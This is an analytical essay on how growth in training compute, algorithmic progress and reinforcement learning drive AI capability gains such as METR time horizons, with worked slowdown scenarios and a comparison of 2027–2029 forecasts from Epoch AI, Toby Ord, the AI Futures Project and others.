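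The time horizon has grown much faster than the scaling law would suggest. If a model's mistakes per step fell in proportion to its reducible prediction error, fivefold annual growth in training compute would reduce them by 22% a year. The model could then handle tasks about 28% longer each year, whereas the actual time horizon has grown eightfold a year. Either models improve much faster at the hard steps than at prediction on average, or most of the growth in time horizons comes from something other than larger training runs.

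### Why the trends can't simply be divided

Dividing the growth in capability by the growth in compute gives different estimates of how much capability a doubling adds, depending on which compute is counted.

| Quantity that doubles | Annual growth factor | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The world's quarterly additions | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's capacity | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 | 6.0 |
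| Training compute × algorithmic progress | 15 | 3.6 |

None of these figures shows the effect of compute alone. Several things have grown at the same time, so dividing capability gains by the growth in compute attributes the effects of all of them to compute. The rise of reasoning models shows how misleading this can be. Training compute had been growing 5-fold a year since 2020, which gives an apparent gain of 2.6 points per doubling for models without reasoning and 6.0 with reasoning models. The apparent gain rose because developers had found a new way to use compute, not because a doubling of training compute suddenly became more than twice as powerful in September 2024.

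To measure the effect of compute directly, a developer would have to train the same kind of model with the same methods at several scales and test each one. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for prediction error. Labs also do this when they prepare a large training run, but rarely publish the results.

### Better algorithms

The last row of the table includes algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, with a range of 2 to 6. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Its 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

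Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. On these figures, it grows 15-fold a year, or 10- to 30-fold given the range for algorithms. If each doubling of effective compute raised the index by the same amount, doubling training compute alone would add 3 to 4 points, around half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For models without reasoning, the same calculation gives 1 to 2 points. These are probably the most useful rough figures for the effect of doubling training compute, but they assume that algorithms and compute contribute separately.

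*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the progress in algorithms depends on compute. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this gain, they removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and others from earlier research added less than another 10-fold. The total was under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year in the earlier estimate.

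Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, with the older LSTM at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extended this trend to frontier-sized models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Most of the other innovations they tested helped small and large models about equally.

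If this is right, separate estimates for algorithms and compute credit algorithms with gains that were impossible without more compute, and slower growth in compute would also slow measured progress in algorithms. However, the large-scale gain is extrapolated from smaller experiments and comes mostly from a single change that dates from 2017. It is still unclear how much the innovations of the past two years depend on scale.

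Labs also need compute to find better algorithms. Final training runs take only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, so most of any increase goes to experiments and other research. A doubling might help progress more through these experiments than through a larger final run. But no one has measured well how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have twice the compute, because labs have added researchers, and recently AI assistance, along with the compute.

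### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Reasoning models changed how labs use compute in two ways. Labs train these models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also use more inference-time compute, which lets the finished model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. An April 2026 report by Denain and Barry, summarised by Epoch AI, found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models.

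Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that both methods use compute less efficiently than ordinary training. In ordinary training, a model learns something from every token it predicts. In RL, it may write many thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this reduces the information available for a model to learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Chips also do less computation per hour in RL. Denain and Wu assume that they reach at most 20% of their peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% in ordinary training.

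Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Ord found that matching the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (RL) compute. He combines this with estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times the training compute, and concludes that RL compute has to grow a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in ordinary training compute. At that rate, doubling RL compute improves a model only about as much as a 26% increase in ordinary training compute.

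The early gains from RL took little extra compute because labs started with so little RL. Epoch AI assumes that training OpenAI's first reasoning models took an extra 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. A lab at 10% could increase its RL compute tenfold while raising its total training compute by only about 80%. The next tenfold increase would make the total 5.5 times as large, and any further increase in RL would raise the total by nearly the same proportion. Ord thinks that by late 2025 labs had already made most of the RL increases that add little to total compute.

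He also argues that much of RL's benefit comes from making longer reasoning useful. If so, the better answers require more compute every time someone uses the model, and that compute comes from the same fleet that serves other customers.

The evidence for Ord's exchange rate is limited because it comes mainly from graphs of one model family's results on a mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's summary of Denain's reply to Ord's argument about cost, Denain accepts that the framing is useful but says that the data on RL are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. A question that takes a long, expensive chain of reasoning to answer this year may take only a short one with next year's model.

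Capability also kept rising after Ord wrote. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was slightly above the index's trend. The index should have begun to rise more slowly that year if, by late 2025, RL had run out of gains that took little compute and nothing had replaced it. Labs may have found better ways to do RL, or their growing fleets of chips may have let them use less efficient methods. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown only from 2027.

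## How capability forecasts depend on compute growth

If compute grows more slowly, AI models will probably improve more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on other sources of progress, especially better algorithms, which may themselves need more compute.

### A worked slowdown

Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by another 3, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose also that the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubles every 4 months. Effective compute then doubles 3.9 times a year (2.3 from compute and 1.6 from algorithms), which produces 3 doublings of the time horizon.

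If growth in training compute falls to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving as fast as before, effective compute doubles 2.9 times a year instead of 3.9, which is 26% slower. The time horizon then doubles every 5.4 months. But training compute itself doubles only 1.3 times a year instead of 2.3, which is 43% slower. If algorithmic progress also slows by 43%, the time horizon doubles only every 7 months.

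| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Slowdown in progress | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | – | 4 months |
| 2.5 | 3 | 26% | 5.4 months |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 43% | 7 months |
| 1 (no growth) | 3 | 59% | 9.9 months |
| 1 (no growth) | 1 (no gain) | 100% | never doubles |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that every doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 70%, however capable models become. They also assume that nothing else affects the time horizon, that labs turn compute into finished models without delay, and that AI doesn't speed up research.

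A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. A time horizon of 16 hours has to double 3.4 more times to reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. That takes 14 months at the original rate and 18 or 24 months at the slower rates. Reaching a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes 28 months at the original rate and 37 or 49 at the slower ones.

### A model in which everything slows together

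Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithms would slow along with compute. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ reflects how much research gains from more experiments. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. So if a lab's compute for training and for experiments both double half as often, the time horizon also doubles half as often.

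The model assumes that experiments limit research and that researchers, whether human or AI, do not. It therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth rate of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

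They tested part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but were built with nearly the same methods. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. This relationship held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute but weakened somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

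The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that computation per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. On this projection, OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would reach a one-month time horizon with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. With an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

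The delay is longer for the higher standard because models are further from meeting it, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after 2028. If each doubling of compute helps less than the one before, models reach week-long tasks seven years late, rather than two years late as in the main forecast.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result less formally. It projects that by 2030 to 2032 models will complete month-long tasks half the time, but not yet 80% of the time. It predicts that scaling will slow further after that because of cost, since a single 5 GW campus would already cost about $200 billion.

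### What has happened since

Time horizons have grown much faster than they did in the data behind these forecasts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, a time horizon of 39 minutes and used a past doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, models would have reached 16 hours around September 2027, but in May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

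This makes 2033 look too late for month-long tasks. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, models would reach that length by spring 2030 even if the time horizon doubled only every 14 months, half the old rate. That date is uncertain because 16 hours is the limit of what METR can measure reliably. One of the researchers behind the measure also warned in a note published by METR (2026) that people overstate its precision.

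The faster growth also casts doubt on the link between time horizons and compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, points out that both had grown 3- to 4-fold a year, but then the growth of time horizons sped up while that of compute costs did not. The author thinks labs found a cheap source of progress in reinforcement learning (RL). If so, capability depends less on total compute than it seemed to, at least while labs can find new methods like this. The author still expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of compute.

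The test on Llama and Qwen gives a rough idea of how much of the recent growth in time horizons came from something other than effective compute. If doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%, then 15-fold growth in effective compute a year doubles the time horizon about every 7 months, which was the trend before 2024. The recent trend is a doubling every 4 months, so something else, such as RL or longer reasoning, must account for the difference.

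The worked example attributes all progress to effective compute, so it may exaggerate the effect of a slowdown. With a 37% gain per doubling, a drop to 2.5-fold growth in training compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by 15% if algorithmic progress were unaffected, or by 25% if it slowed in proportion. These smaller figures hold only if the other source of progress continues at its current rate. If it stops, the time horizon returns to the 7-month trend even if compute growth doesn't slow.

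Whitfill and colleagues' assumption about compute has held up better than the dates they forecast. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since 2025, but it still plans to add capacity more slowly after 2027, growing by about 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that slowdown would roughly halve the growth rate of time horizons.

### Whether AI researchers could make up the difference

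If training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold to keep effective compute growing 15-fold. AI could make this possible by doing more of the research. In its original paper, METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The best models of 2026 have come close to that level or passed it.

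Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this effect is. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, more productive research improves algorithms, and better algorithms lead to better AI. They ask when this loop could keep progress accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

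return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress would therefore sustain itself if a one-point gain in a model's ECI score made research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

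Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9% for each point a model's score increases. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers' work. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

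The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that all algorithmic advances together amount to a 10-fold improvement a year. Using that figure doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But if a doubling of effective compute adds only 3.6 ECI points, as the index's recent growth suggests, the threshold rises to 19%. The evidence favours their conclusion that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but not by a wide margin.

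The gain per point also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But some improvements are tightly limited. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's potential speed, AI can at most double its efficiency.

AI could make up for slower compute growth without progress becoming self-sustaining. For algorithms to improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, AI would have to double research effort every year, on top of the usual growth in staff and experiments. The ECI rises by about 14 points a year. If each point raised research effort by 9%, AI would increase that effort 3.4-fold a year, which is more than enough. At 4% per point, the increase would be 1.8-fold, which is nearly enough.

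### Research needs experiments

This calculation assumes that experiments keep growing at the usual rate, but a slowdown in compute would slow them too. AIs doing research might come up with many more ideas than a lab has the chips to test. *AI 2027*'s compute forecast allows for this by having the leading lab use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10% for running these AIs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour could replace human labour in research, says a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress but leaves this out of its model.

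Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, which is called the elasticity of substitution. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the labs responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads a lab to use 2% more compute per employee. Labour and compute can largely replace each other when the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either limits research when it is below 1.

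Two measures of compute gave opposite answers. Measuring it by the amount of calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce compute. Measuring it by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of its largest models gave –0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

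The answers differ because the largest models keep growing. If a lab's research compute grows 4-fold in a year while its largest training run grows 5-fold, the lab can run 20% fewer full-scale experiments. Because these experiments grew, their cost rose faster than researchers' pay even as computation got cheaper, yet labs didn't replace experiments with more researchers.

How much extra research labour helps depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI gives a lab 100 times as much research labour but no extra compute. Total research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58 and doesn't rise if it is zero.

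The data are too weak to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The answer also depends on how well researchers can use small models to predict how large ones will behave. If small experiments are usually enough, labour can replace a good deal of compute.

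### What forecasters expect from 2027 to 2029

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects the fastest progress. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, partly because the group assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

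Rapid progress in coding then brought the dates forward again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's August 2026 update moved its forecasts slightly earlier. In that update, co-author Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030.

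One of the group's methods extrapolates from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles coding speed, that the gain over normal speed doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. This method has no term for compute. If slower compute growth lengthened the doubling time by the same proportion as in the harsher case of the worked example, where it rises from 4 months to 7, the date would move to about September 2029.

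The group's full model includes compute growth, and *AI 2027* already projected that chip production would grow more slowly after 2027. But the forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and deliberate pauses like those of 2026. Either could delay the milestone even if the model is right.

Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought RL had some gains left, since labs could increase its compute about 10-fold before it matched that of ordinary training, and perhaps another 10-fold after that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. DeepMind's formula implies only about 90 times as much, excluding the error that no model can remove.

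*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms and chips alone would increase effective compute about 4.2-fold a year, or 10-fold every 1.6 years. In the worked example, the time horizon would then double every 7.5 months. This estimate depends on algorithms continuing to improve 3-fold a year even if compute grew more slowly, which is the point in dispute.

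Epoch AI expects frontier labs' compute to grow more slowly within a few years but sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Labs could still add chips every year, buy better ones, and find new methods with the compute they have. If training compute grew 1.8-fold a year, about what flat spending on chips would allow at first, the time horizon in the worked example would double every 6.4 months. If algorithmic progress also slowed in proportion, the time horizon would double every 11 months. Either would be a clear slowdown, but models would still improve a great deal in a few years.

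Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that scaling up language models won't produce human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world works or how to plan in it. On his view, more compute could keep raising scores in mathematics and coding without correcting these weaknesses.

| View | What it predicts for 2027–2029 that the others do not |
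|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace a leading lab's programmers, perhaps by mid-2028, and then speeds up research despite slower compute growth |
| Whitfill and colleagues' model | Progress slows from about 2028, in proportion to the growth of research and training compute |
| Ord | Progress slows from 2027, even if labs' compute keeps growing as planned |
| Epoch AI | Progress continues through any slowdown in compute, with no sudden stop |
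| LeCun | Language models stay short of human-level intelligence, however much compute they get |

Some of these predictions can be true together. Ord could be right about 2027 and Epoch AI about 2029, and an AI could replace most programmers without the understanding of the physical world that LeCun considers essential.

The year 2027 should be especially informative because OpenAI plans to keep expanding its computing capacity quickly until the end of it. If progress slows that year anyway, Ord's explanation will look stronger than one based on a shortage of chips. But a slowdown may be hard to see in benchmark scores. Ord points out that labs can keep raising them by using more computing power for each answer, and that RL helps most on tasks where a computer can check the result, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Progress could therefore slow in other kinds of work before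 it slows on benchmarks.
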